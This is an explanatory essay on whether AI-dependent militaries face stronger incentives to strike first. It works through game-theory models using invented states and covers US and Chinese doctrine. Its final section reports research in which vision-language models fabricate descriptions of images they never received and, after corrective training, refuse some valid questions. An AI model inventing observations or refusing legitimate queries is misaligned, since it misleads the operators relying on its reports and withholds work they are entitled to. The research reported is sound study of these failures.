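# Striking first in a crisis fought with AI, and the position of the side that acts second

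## What does it mean for a crisis to reward acting first?

First-strike advantage is the difference between the result a state expects if it attacks first and the result it expects if its opponent does. Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling worried about it mainly in relation to nuclear weapons. Armed forces now rely on satellites, data networks and artificial intelligence (AI) for much of their fighting, and an opponent may be able to jam, hack or destroy parts of these systems early in a war. This raises the questions of whether a state in a crisis has more reason than before to attack first, and what the side that acts second can still do.

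Two invented states, Corvia and Tarn, dispute a strait, but neither wants a war. Both keep missile launchers on trucks that move every few hours, and both search for the other's launchers in the same way. Satellites photograph the coast, a data link carries the pictures to a computing centre, and AI software identifies the trucks and proposes targets to a commander. One night two patrol ships collide, and both governments put their forces on alert. At two in the morning Corvia's engineers lose the signal from one satellite. The cause could be a fault, or it could be Tarn's jammers clearing the way for an attack. Corvia's generals tell their president that they know where Tarn's launchers are now, but that the trucks will have moved within the hour. If they lose a second satellite, they say, they will be firing at places the trucks have already left. Tarn's generals, meanwhile, have watched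 Corvia's aircraft take off. They expect their main computing centre to be the first target, and without it they would have to coordinate their response by telephone, using the previous day's maps.

Suppose Corvia's planners score outcomes from 0 to 100. They expect 60 from a war in which Corvia strikes first and 30 from a war in which Tarn does, so Corvia's first-strike advantage is 30 points. Say 10 of those points have nothing to do with computers, because they come from catching ships in harbour and aircraft on the ground. The other 20 come from acting before Tarn can disable Corvia's sensors, links and command, or use its own to respond. Those 20 points are the *speed premium*, and they create what strategists call use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to use a capability now because it may soon be destroyed, blocked or obsolete.

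The *second mover* is the side that is struck first and must respond. It is in a *degraded decision environment* when it has lost sensors, communications, data or leaders, or when an opponent has jammed or falsified its signals and data. It must still decide what to do, but it has poor information and its orders may not arrive.

*Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when war seems likely. A large first-strike advantage does not by itself destroy it, because Corvia's president also has to compare the 60 points with what she expects if the night passes without an attack. If peace is worth 85 to her, striking first is the worse choice unless she is fairly confident that Tarn is about to attack anyway. Strategic stability is a related but narrower idea. The *Introduction* to a roundtable on emerging technologies in the Texas National Security Review defines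 it as mutual deterrence in which rivals have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use.

*Pre-emption* means attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. A *preventive attack* means attacking now because one expects to be weaker later, without believing that an attack is imminent. People often confuse the two, partly because governments that start preventive wars like to call them pre-emptive. A state on the verge of pre-emption may hold back if it gets an hour of reassurance or a communications network that can survive an attack, but neither does much to restrain a state that fears its rival's growth over the next five years. A preventive attacker chooses its own date, but it will still strike the enemy's radars and command posts in the opening minutes, because that is sensible in any war. An opening strike on networks is therefore evidence that the attacker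 valued speed, but not that fear of an imminent attack caused the war.

### From sensor to weapon

Soldiers call the sequence that ends in a strike the *kill chain*. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes it as designating, identifying and striking targets. It starts with sensors, which include satellites, drones, aircraft, radars and radio receivers. Data links carry their data to analysts, who work out what an object is, where it is and whether it matters. A commander then decides whether to strike, considering the analysis, orders, law and other demands on the same weapons. The order travels by another link to a ship, aircraft or battery, which fires. Sensors then check whether the strike worked, and the cycle restarts. *Command and control* is the people, posts, networks and procedures through which leaders follow all this and direct their forces.

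AI is used mostly in the middle of the chain, between the sensor and the commander. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesperson for US Central Command, said in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) that the software does the initial screening of incoming data, while human analysts handle verification and higher-level analysis. Software of this kind, which sorts sensor data, proposes targets or suggests courses of action to a human commander, is called a *decision-support system*. It saves the most time where data are most plentiful, but it needs those data to keep arriving. A staff officer with a paper map can work, slowly, from one radio report an hour, while a program built to compare thousands of images is of little use once the images stop.

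### American practice, and two kinds of speed

The US armed forces increasingly run the middle of the chain on the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) traces the system to Project Maven, which Pentagon leaders launched in 2017 to get software that could detect, tag and track objects or people in images from aircraft and satellites. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. By March 2026 all US combatant commands, the regional and functional headquarters that run operations, were using the system, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

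On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He also called AI-enabled decision-making the cornerstone of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform from which commanders direct forces is "fundamentally" different from one that shares information and shows everyone the same picture. This matters for the side that acts second, because an army that issues orders through the same software could lose its means of doing so along with the shared picture.

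The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) makes the official case for haste. In this memorandum, issued on 9 January under the department's new name, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "Speed wins" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.) He wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He set up a board that can waive any testing or certification rule not set by statute, and ordered work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

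Hegseth's passage on speed concerns how fast the department adopts AI, and the measures he lists are learning speed, cycle time and adoption rates. He does not claim that the side which shoots first in a crisis will win. The memorandum does affect crises indirectly, through exercises. Hegseth told the department's cost office to review the resources of any exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, so commanders who want to keep their exercise budgets will train with the software switched on. They may still practise losing it halfway through, but the memorandum does not reward them for doing so. Forces that rarely practise without their networks drift towards *digital dependence*, the inability to fight well once networks and data are gone.

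In a video of 11 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI tools let American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). He said that work that had taken hours now took far less, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when (also reported in WDEF, *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*). His statement is good evidence that the US command believes it has this speed advantage, but it does little to show that the belief is right, because he gave no error rates and no comparison with a campaign run without the tools. The Arms Control Association also reports a concern that officers who must approve targets at that pace may rely too heavily on the system. The belief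 alone is enough to concern a state watching from outside, because if American commanders expect to complete a decision before their opponent can react, the opponent has a reason to act before they start.

### Chinese doctrine on attacking information systems

Chinese military writers have worked out in some detail how to disable such a system. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a RAND study of Chinese military textbooks and journals, Engstrom (2018) explains that officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) learned from the American-led victories over Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999 that a side could win by stopping the enemy's forces from working together, without annihilating them. They built this lesson into a theory of victory called system destruction warfare, which aims to paralyse the enemy's "operational system", the network of command, sensors, weapons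 and support through which it fights.

The texts list four kinds of target, in a rough order of importance that Chinese authors still debated when Engstrom wrote:

- the flow of information, above all the data links that feed the command organisation, so that units end up "information isolated"
- the essential capabilities of the system, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower
- the physical nodes and networks that house those capabilities
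- the timing of the enemy's cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation.

In an attack on timing, the PLA might wait until the enemy has found a target and chosen a missile battery to hit it, then destroy the battery just before the order arrives. Enemy staff must notice the loss, find another battery and run the cycle again, by which time the target may have gone. Each repetition delays the enemy, even if its total losses are small.

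Engstrom warned that many of the capabilities in these books were aspirations, and his study is eight years old. Later accounts suggest that the idea has survived and now includes AI. In June 2025 the US Army's training command judged that the PLA would focus first on command and control, to paralyse decisions and disrupt communications (TRADOC, 2025). The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes the PLA's current core concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, as a plan to use networked sensors, big data and AI to find and exploit weak points in the US operational system. These are a rival's accounts, but Chinese publications suggest the same. *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-affiliated journals and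 newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. Many of them dealt with putting AI into kill chains to make them faster, larger and cheaper. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that, after the fighting in Iran, the army's own newspaper, PLA Daily, urged quicker adoption and called AI-driven warfare a "turning point".

Most of this writing is about what to hit once a war is under way, and it does not settle whether to start one. The nearest thing to a statement on timing is second-hand. The trade magazine IMR reports that authoritative PLA texts call for space, cyber and electronic attacks to paralyse enemy command "early in a conflict", which is still after the conflict has begun. But Wuthnow, in slides for the US National Defense University, notes that the theory works only if one's own system can continue to function. That condition pushes towards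 haste, because a general who plans to win by blinding the enemy has to consider that the enemy might blind his side first.

PLA authors seem to recognize their own side's vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues found that these writers worried about scarce data, software backdoors, and enemies using AI against them, but paid little attention to the risk that AI might escalate a crisis. They may have overlooked this risk, or Chinese officers may discuss it only in private.

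### The argument in five links

The case that AI makes crises more dangerous in this way depends on five claims, each of which needs the ones before it:

1. Forces that fight with AI depend on sensors, links and computers that an opponent can reach.
2. An opponent can disable enough of them in the first hours of a war to matter.
3. The side hit first then decides badly, because it sees less, hears late and cannot be sure that its orders arrive.
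4. Leaders on both sides know this, and each knows that the other knows.
5. Both are therefore tempted to go first.

Doctrine and budgets support the claim about dependence fairly well for both powers. Maven is an example on the American side. On the Chinese side, the Pentagon counted more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites in January 2024, over three times the number in 2018. It also judged that China's networks of sensors and command links largely determine how far the PLA can reach. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has described a paradox in which the networks that make a force more capable also make it more vulnerable.

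A textbook can show that an army intends to blind its enemy early on, but not that it is able to. In *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), the Takshashila Institution expects the PLA to use AI to find vulnerable nodes in an opponent's network, but also notes a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and the inflated expectations around military AI.

It is also unclear whether the side that acts second decides badly. The roundtable's *Introduction* suggests that it may, because armies have an incentive to corrupt the data that an enemy's AI relies on, and because people under intense time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. It adds that the same technologies can help. As long as these systems keep working, surveillance satellites give leaders more time to understand a crisis, and good software may pick out the signals that matter.

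The pressure to strike first depends on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. A president who wrongly thinks her satellites are fragile will feel that pressure in full, but she will feel none if they are fragile and she doesn't know it. Confident public statements about the software's speed can therefore create some of this pressure whether or not the software works as claimed.

The argument needs all five claims to be true, so moderate doubts about each of them add up. If each had a four-in-five chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all five would be true only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The chances are probably not independent, since a war that exposed one side's networks as fragile would also change what leaders believe, so the figure is only a reminder that a plausible story may not be likely.

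The last step, from knowing that one's forces are vulnerable to being tempted to strike first, is the most important to quantify. Corvia's president could accept that her satellites are exposed, that Tarn can blind them, and that she would then fight badly, and still not launch her missiles, because she values a morning without war at 85 points and the best war she could have at 60. She might change her mind if she thought Tarn was likely enough to attack before dawn.

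## When is the advantage of striking first large enough to cause war?

Each side can strike or wait, so Corvia's president faces four possible outcomes. Peace (P), a war in which she strikes first (F) and a war in which Tarn strikes first (S) have the same scores as before. The fourth (B) is a war in which both sides launch at about the same time.

| | Tarn waits | Tarn strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Corvia waits | P = 85 | S = 30 |
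| Corvia strikes | F = 60 | B = 45 |

The 45 is a new guess and, like the other scores, purely illustrative. Let q be the chance, in her judgement, that Tarn strikes tonight. If she strikes, she can expect (1 − q)F + qB. If she waits, she can expect (1 − q)P + qS. Striking is the better choice when

q(B − S) > (1 − q)(P − F).

The left side is what she saves by not sitting still under an attack, weighted by the chance that one is coming. The right side is what she throws away by starting a war that would not otherwise have happened, weighted by the chance that Tarn was going to wait. Solving for q gives a threshold. She should strike if

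q > (P − F) / [(P − F) + (B − S)].

For Corvia this is 25/(25 + 15), or 0.625, so she should not strike unless she thinks an attack is clearly more likely than not. The formula applies only when P is greater than F and B is greater than S. If a war she started were worth more to her than peace, she would attack even if she had no fear of being attacked. Fear would not justify striking first if being hit first were no worse for her than a simultaneous exchange.

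Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". He was an economist at RAND, the US research organization, and was writing about American and Soviet nuclear forces. His version is simpler because it assumes that a side that strikes gets the same result whatever its opponent has decided. This sets B equal to F, which would lower Corvia's threshold to 25/55, or about 0.45. The threshold therefore depends heavily on what the president expects to happen if both sides strike at once, and nobody knows much about that.

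The threshold also shows why the fate of the second mover matters so much. In another illustrative case, P = 100, F = 60, B = 20 and S = 0, so the threshold is 40/(40 + 20), or 0.67. Now suppose Tarn acquires jammers that would leave Corvia helpless if Tarn went first, so that S falls to −60 and nothing else changes. The threshold drops to 40/(40 + 80), or 0.33. Corvia gains no more from attacking than it did before, and attacking is still 40 points worse than peace, but it is now the better choice once the chance of being attacked exceeds one in three.

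Ellsberg used the formula to judge weapons, including a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. These missiles would do little to spoil a Soviet surprise attack, because the attack would destroy them on the ground. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union, so the Soviet threshold would fall. They would also make such a strike more attractive to the United States, giving Moscow more reason to expect one. Missile submarines have roughly the opposite effect, since they can survive an attack and retaliate without adding much to a first strike. An AI targeting centre in a single known building looks more like the fixed missiles, because it is most useful at the start of a war and an opponent who hits it first takes most of that usefulness away.

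All this assumes that a leader weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, doubted that leaders would do so in a nuclear crisis. He argued that peacetime analysts tend to work with the expected case, while decision-makers under stress would probably give a lot of weight to the worst case, or to the best case if they were desperate. If Corvia's staff expect S to be 0 but cannot rule out −60, and the president decides based on −60, her threshold halves even though neither side's forces have changed. Davis relied on invented scenarios and research into human reasoning, because there is no data on nuclear first strikes between two nuclear powers. He also saw reasons for optimism, since political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations and care enormously about avoiding damage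 to even a small part of their country.

### Can fear feed on itself?

Tarn's president has a threshold too, and each president knows the other has one. Corvia may therefore fear an attack that Tarn would launch only because it feared Corvia. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could build on one another until two rational sides fought a war neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he introduces the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

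Schelling first tried to add up a chain of suspicions: the chance that the other side wants to attack, the chance that it thinks we want to, the chance that it thinks we think it wants to, and so on. He gave this up because nothing in the situation determines the later terms. Each would be a separate guess, and the guesser would have to choose arbitrarily where to stop.

His first working model starts with the probability that each side will attack without good reason, perhaps through irrationality or by accident. He assumed that both sides know both probabilities, and that they choose peace when both can see it is the best outcome for both. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being caught by surprise −0.5.

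Suppose each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking for no good reason. Waiting is then worth 0.64 to each side and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If one side's chance rises to 0.8, waiting is worth −0.14 to the other side and attacking 0.1. The other side therefore attacks, and the first side, anticipating this, attacks too. Attacking becomes the better choice when the chance rises above 0.5, the threshold that the strike-or-wait formula gives for these payoffs.

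Below that point, the fears do not compound. A chance of 0.2 stays at 0.2 because each side can see that the other is not frightened enough to fire. Above it, war becomes certain. A side can therefore gain by being less able to surprise its opponent. If Tarn is prone to accidents, and Corvia is tempted to strike first because it is good at surprise, both would do better if Corvia visibly gave up some of that ability. Schelling compared them to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

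Fear does feed on itself in two other models. In one, the householder and the burglar frighten each other, and each becomes more likely to shoot as his fear grows, without calculating anything.

In the other model, which does not depend on nervousness, each side has an imperfect warning system and must choose how much evidence to demand before it retaliates. If it demands less, it will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. When Tarn looks more dangerous, Corvia lowers its standard of evidence. This makes Corvia more likely to launch by mistake, so Tarn lowers its own standard, which makes Tarn more dangerous to Corvia in turn.

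Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that whenever one side's chance of attacking rises by a point, the other side's chance of a mistaken launch rises by half a point. A one-point rise on Corvia's side adds half a point to Tarn's, then a quarter of a point to Corvia's, and so on. Corvia's total rise is about 1.3 points. If each side reacts by 0.9 of a point, the total is more than 5 points, and if each reacts point for point, it never settles. In Schelling's terms, the process settles only if the product of the two reactions is less than one.

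A decision-support system can serve as a warning system of this kind, and someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it raises an alarm. Better software could reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. Schelling cautioned that such improvements do not always calm a crisis, because they also change how sensitive each side wants its system to be. The two sides' reactions to each other do not always escalate, either. If an opponent that looks more dangerous has also become harder to surprise, launching by mistake has worse consequences, and a side may respond by demanding more evidence.

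In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) thought it far-fetched that two states which both preferred peace, and would attack only if they expected an attack, could not settle the matter by talking. He also cited earlier work by Robert Powell, which found no such spiral of mutual fear between rational adversaries.

This objection is fair, but it holds only if the two sides can talk and believe what they hear. Schelling's reassuring result similarly requires each side to know how accident-prone the other is. Corvia's president at two in the morning cannot tell a broken satellite from a jammed one. Ellsberg suggested that the interaction matters most when both sides' thresholds are low. If both need to be 90 per cent sure of an attack before they fire, some mutual suspicion is harmless.

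### The room for a settlement

Talking would not be enough if one side wanted to attack even when it was sure the other would not. Fearon tried to explain how this could happen between rational states. War is costly, so there should be some way of dividing the strait that both sides prefer to fighting, and he asked what could stop them from agreeing on one.

Let the strait be worth 1 in total, with a share x for Corvia and 1 − x for Tarn. Corvia wins a war with probability pf if it attacks first and ps if Tarn does. In Fearon's notation the war costs the two sides cA and cB, which here are Corvia's costs and Tarn's. Corvia can expect pf − cA from attacking, so it will keep to a deal only if x is at least that much. Tarn wins with probability 1 − ps if it attacks first, so it will keep to a deal only if 1 − x is at least 1 − ps − cB, which means that x can be no more than ps + cB. A peaceful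 division must therefore satisfy

pf − cA ≤ x ≤ ps + cB,

and one exists only if

pf − ps ≤ cA + cB.

The difference that going first makes to the odds must not exceed the combined costs of the war.

As the advantage of striking first grows, the range of divisions that keep the peace can quickly disappear. Suppose, for illustration, that war costs each side 0.15. If the odds are even whoever attacks, any share for Corvia between 0.35 and 0.65 will keep the peace. If going first raises a side's chance of winning to 0.6 and going second lowers it to 0.4, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. If those chances are 0.7 and 0.3, Corvia would insist on at least 0.55 and Tarn would allow it at most 0.45, so no division would keep the peace.

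Even in that last case, both sides would rather split the strait equally, which gives each 0.5, than attack each other at the same moment with even odds, which gives each an expected 0.35. But either could agree to the split, then attack first and expect 0.55, and both know it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither gunslinger can make a believable promise not to shoot, because there is no sheriff to enforce it. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because one of them may be dead by then.

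Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause war. European leaders in 1914 apparently thought it was extremely large, yet their countries had stayed at peace with the same weapons until that July. Leaders became concerned about the military advantage of going first only late in the crisis, and they still had to weigh it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thought preventive motives for war were more common than pre-emptive ones.

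He expected first-strike advantages to contribute to war mostly by narrowing the range, which makes other causes of war harder to deal with. Suppose the strait's value lies in two islands, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and neither can be shared. With a range from 0.35 to 0.65, the only workable peace is one island each. If a first-strike advantage narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, that settlement fails, because whichever side gets the smaller island does better by attacking.

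A narrow range also leaves less room for misjudging the other side, and states often have good reason to hide what they can do. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Telling the Russians this might have produced a better offer, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A state that has found a way into its rival's command network faces the same problem, because the rival will fix the weakness if the state reveals it in order to bargain.

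"Offensive advantage" can mean three things in Fearon's account, and only the first produces the gunslingers' problem. If attacking first improves a side's odds of winning, the bargaining range can vanish. If it only reduces the attacker's losses from fighting, the range narrows but some deal remains possible. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may become more cautious. A strike that blinds the enemy could have any of these effects, so knowing that AI favours the attacker is not enough to tell whether it makes war more likely.

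*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) points out that empirical research on whether offensive advantages cause war has lagged behind the theory.

### The cost of choosing to talk

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell explains how an advantage of going first undermines negotiation. In his model, one side can attack or propose a division of the territory. If it makes a proposal, the other side can accept it, or refuse and then consider attacking. Making an offer therefore gives the other side the chance to attack first. Suppose the side that attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning and the other side has 0.3. If Corvia makes an offer and Tarn responds by attacking, Corvia's chance of winning is 0.4 lower than if it had attacked first.

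Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the thing in dispute after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. The side about to grow stronger would like to offer the other enough to prevent a war, but this would usually require promises about the future, which it will want to break once it is stronger. The other side expects this, so it fights before it loses its advantage.

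Preventive war follows the same logic, except that the shift in power comes from something slow, such as a rival's economic growth. So do some disputes over strategic territory like the Golan Heights, where making a concession weakens a state's position in later disputes. A programme that will give Tarn better targeting software in two years therefore poses the same kind of problem as a jammer that Tarn could switch on in ten minutes. In either case Tarn can promise not to exploit its new strength, but it has trouble making the promise binding. Fearon adds that the declining side in a preventive war fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and may not fear an attack.

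Powell counts the costs of war differently from Fearon, and the comparison is a useful warning about reading too much into the numbers. He assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and that going first adds f to a side's chance of winning while going second subtracts f. No settlement exists when

2f(1 − d) > d.

To match the earlier example, let d be 0.3 and f be 0.2. The left side comes to 0.28, so there is a narrow range of possible settlements, from 0.49 to 0.51, where Fearon's formula found none. The results differ because the winner bears the damage in Powell's version. A side with a 0.7 chance of winning can expect to bear damage of 0.21, compared with a fixed 0.15 in Fearon's. When the advantage is near the threshold for war, whether a settlement exists therefore depends on who bears the damage. If the advantage is large and war does little damage, neither formula leaves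 room for a settlement.

### Could a larger advantage make states better off?

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that as attacking gets easier, the welfare of states falls to a low point and then rises again. This partly contradicts most writers on the subject, who think that easier attack makes the world worse. They posted the second version of the paper in October 2024, without peer review.

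In one model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The loser of a war disappears, and the winner takes everything and never needs an army again. When defence is strong, neither side attacks and both can spend little on arms, which is the best outcome. As attacking gets easier, each has to spend more to deter the other.

Once attack is easy enough for war to break out, making it easier still has two benefits. Striking first starts to matter more than having the larger army, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end sooner, because an attack is more likely to decide the war than to stall. In Japan, for example, more than a century of fighting among warlords ended around 1600, after new weapons and military organization had made it possible to conquer and hold large areas.

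Even if this is right, it does not weaken the argument that a large first-strike advantage causes war. Welfare recovers in the model because a war takes place and one state absorbs the other. A strike on satellites and command posts does not do that. Corvia might win the strait and still have to live next to a rebuilt and resentful Tarn. It would also have other neighbours, which a two-state model leaves out. The model's measure of welfare is also an average across the two states, taken before anyone knows which of them will cease to exist.

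The paper says that states are best off when defence is strong, and it lists wars that people expected to be quick but that turned into years of attrition, including Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. If defence is fairly strong today and AI makes attacking somewhat easier, the paper's U-shaped curve implies that things will get worse, because the move is towards the bottom of the U.

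The model does change how peace is valued. The strike-or-wait formula takes P as given, but peace is worth less when both sides must arm heavily to keep it. If keeping up with Tarn's jammers costs Corvia 10 points, P falls from 85 to 75 and the president's threshold falls from 0.625 to 15/(15 + 15), or 0.5. An arms race can therefore make a first strike more tempting even if it leaves the military balance unchanged, because winning a war would also end the spending.

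Bressler and colleagues also describe a case in which war is so destructive that a state would prefer peace even to an attack that was certain to succeed. They conclude that attacking is then never the best response, however strong the attacker's advantage. This seems to go too far, because high costs can remove the temptation to start a war without removing the fear of being hit first. Corvia's president prefers peace to any war, but if she is sure that Tarn's missiles are coming, she still does better to fire, which gets her 45 instead of 30. Under Bressler and colleagues' own payoffs, attacking in that situation stops making sense only if the war leaves the winner no better off than the loser, or if the defender has the advantage.

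### A race between two clocks

Time does not appear directly in these formulas, but speed affects them through the payoffs. A simple way to picture the speed premium is to compare how long the attacker needs to disable the target's links with how long the target needs to detect the attack and decide what to do. If the target decides first, it can send its orders over links that still work; otherwise, the orders may never arrive.

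Suppose, for illustration, that Corvia needs 30 minutes to cut Tarn's links and Tarn needs 45 minutes to detect the attack and decide how to respond. Tarn loses its links 15 minutes before its president decides, so going first gives Corvia a large speed premium. If Tarn then installs AI that spots the attack sooner and lays out the options, cutting its time to 10 minutes, it can respond with its network largely intact, and most of the premium disappears. If Corvia then buys software that finds the critical nodes and coordinates the jamming, cutting its own time to 5 minutes, the premium returns because Tarn again loses its links before it can decide, this time by 5 minutes.

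AI reduced the reward for striking first in one of these steps and restored it in the next. The effect depends on which side AI speeds up and by how much. If AI halved both of the original times, to 15 and 22.5 minutes, Corvia would still finish first, and Tarn's president would have half as long to find out whether the attack was real.

If the target can respond faster, both sides should be less likely to strike first. Tarn has less to lose by waiting, so its threshold rises. Using the earlier payoffs for Tarn, if a quick response means that being struck first leaves it 20 points worse off than a simultaneous exchange, instead of 80, its threshold goes from 0.33 back up to 0.67. Corvia gains less from a surprise attack, so its threshold rises too. But this works only if Tarn still checks the evidence as carefully as before. If it cuts its response time to 10 minutes by requiring less proof,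 it will launch by mistake more often, and Corvia will have more reason to expect an attack, which returns both sides to Schelling's exchange of false alarms.

Each side also has to guess how quickly the other can act. Tarn can time its own staff in exercises, but it can only estimate how long Corvia would need to cut Tarn's links, and a cautious officer will assume a short time. Public claims about speed, like Admiral Cooper's, encourage short estimates. Tarn may then plan for 5 minutes when Corvia would need 30, and wrongly fear that it could not respond in time.

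Tarn can also avoid having to race. If Corvia would need six hours to bring the links down, it hardly matters whether Tarn's president takes 10 minutes or 45. If Tarn's commanders can still work out what is happening and pass on orders after the links fail, Tarn can lose the race without suffering much.

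## What can the side that is struck first still see, say and decide?

How much Tarn suffers if it loses that race depends on what the attack has taken away. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985), Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US Secretary of Defense, divided a command system into command posts, sensors, communications links and the procedures for using them. He and most others who have studied the subject closely had a Soviet nuclear attack in mind. Jammers and conventional missiles do less damage than nuclear warheads, so this literature probably underestimates how long a command system would survive in a war over a strait. The parts of the system are the same, though, and losing each one impairs a different decision.

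### From lost sensors to false data

If Corvia blinds Tarn's satellites and radars, Tarn's president soon loses track of Corvia's mobile launchers and cannot tell how big the attack is. Three wrecked radar stations could be all of a limited strike or the start of an invasion. Carter thought that warning sensors might be most important for recording an attack's nature and scale, which a president needs to know to choose a fitting response and could not easily reconstruct afterwards. Losing the sensors therefore does the most harm to the president's decision about how hard to hit back.

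A radar works again once jamming stops but has to be replaced if it is wrecked. Satellites also depend on ground stations. *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (Lin, 1983), a condensation of a paper by the Australian strategist Desmond Ball, noted that those controlling US satellites were few, expensive to duplicate and unprotected. Carter added that satellites can fail without regular instructions from the ground, so an attacker who cannot reach a satellite may be able to disable it slowly by hitting its control station.

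When links fail, the president may still have good information but cannot be sure that his orders arrive, or what his own forces are doing. Links often fail gradually. To get a message through jamming, a sender can transmit with more power, aim the antenna more narrowly, spread the signal over more frequencies, or send the data more slowly, in effect repeating it until enough gets through. Sending slowly works well for short messages such as a US nuclear launch order, which is half the length of a tweet, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer (Blair 2020, *Loose cannons*). A satellite image is far larger, so a jammed network may still carry orders long after it stops carrying the pictures that AI software needs.

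Tarn's batteries can carry out an order they already hold, but without communication links the president cannot give them new targets or call them off. Planners can decide in advance what forces should do if they hear nothing. In Carter's day, American bombers would have flown to holding points in a crisis and turned for home if no order to attack came.

Leaders can do little without a command post's displays, communications terminals, codes and trained staff. The United States relied on converted Boeing 747s as substitute command posts. A missile from a submarine near the coast could have reached their air base within 10 minutes of launch, and the crew needed several of those minutes to board and take off. Ball estimated that an airborne post could last about three days before tired crews, dwindling engine oil and ruined runways ended its operation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's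 *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*.

If the leaders are dead, the law determines who succeeds them, but units in the field must still learn who the new leaders are and believe their orders. This disrupts the decisions that only political leaders may make, such as widening the war or ending it. Iran's response to the strikes of 2026 is a more recent test of how much a force can do after its leaders have been killed.

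Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that corrupted data and delayed transmission can paralyse decisions as effectively as destroying ships or aircraft. She offers no measurements, but the difficulty of repairing false data supports her argument. A false feed does harm before staff notice it, and they cannot start fixing it until they do. Once they find one, they have reason to doubt the others. This makes every decision harder, including deciding whether an attack is happening at all.

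### AI software on bad inputs

Some AI models used to compare satellite images might keep reporting after the images stop arriving, when they should stop. *Vision-language models* answer written questions about pictures, and *MIRAGE* (2026) found that they will describe a picture even when they have not received one. In the models' written reasoning, these descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. The models seem to infer from the question what the picture probably contained, then describe one that would justify their answer. A model asked which launchers are visible on a stretch of coast might therefore report launchers because the question implied there were some.

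*Mirage Probes* (2026) shows why this is hard to catch. It compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the picture. If the model answers as though it can see the picture even when the picture is missing, its answer with the picture may also rest on guesswork. A single answer does not reveal this, so an operator who sees only the finished report cannot tell whether the model was guessing.

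Ordinary training never teaches a model what to do when the image is missing or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) added training for these cases, partly by making a model distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones. The model stopped inventing answers about blank images, but it still sometimes answered from a wrong image of the same kind as the right one. It also began refusing some questions about suitable images.

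In Tarn's case, a blank image would be a dead feed, and a wrong image of the right kind would be last week's photograph of the same coast, or one that Corvia had planted. Tarn could catch the dead feed without any retraining, with a simple alarm that sounds when no new picture has arrived. The planted photograph is harder to deal with, and an enemy would choose it for that reason. Refusals on good images also cause trouble, because a tool that stops answering in a crisis looks much like one under attack. All three papers tested general models, so they show that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in a military system.

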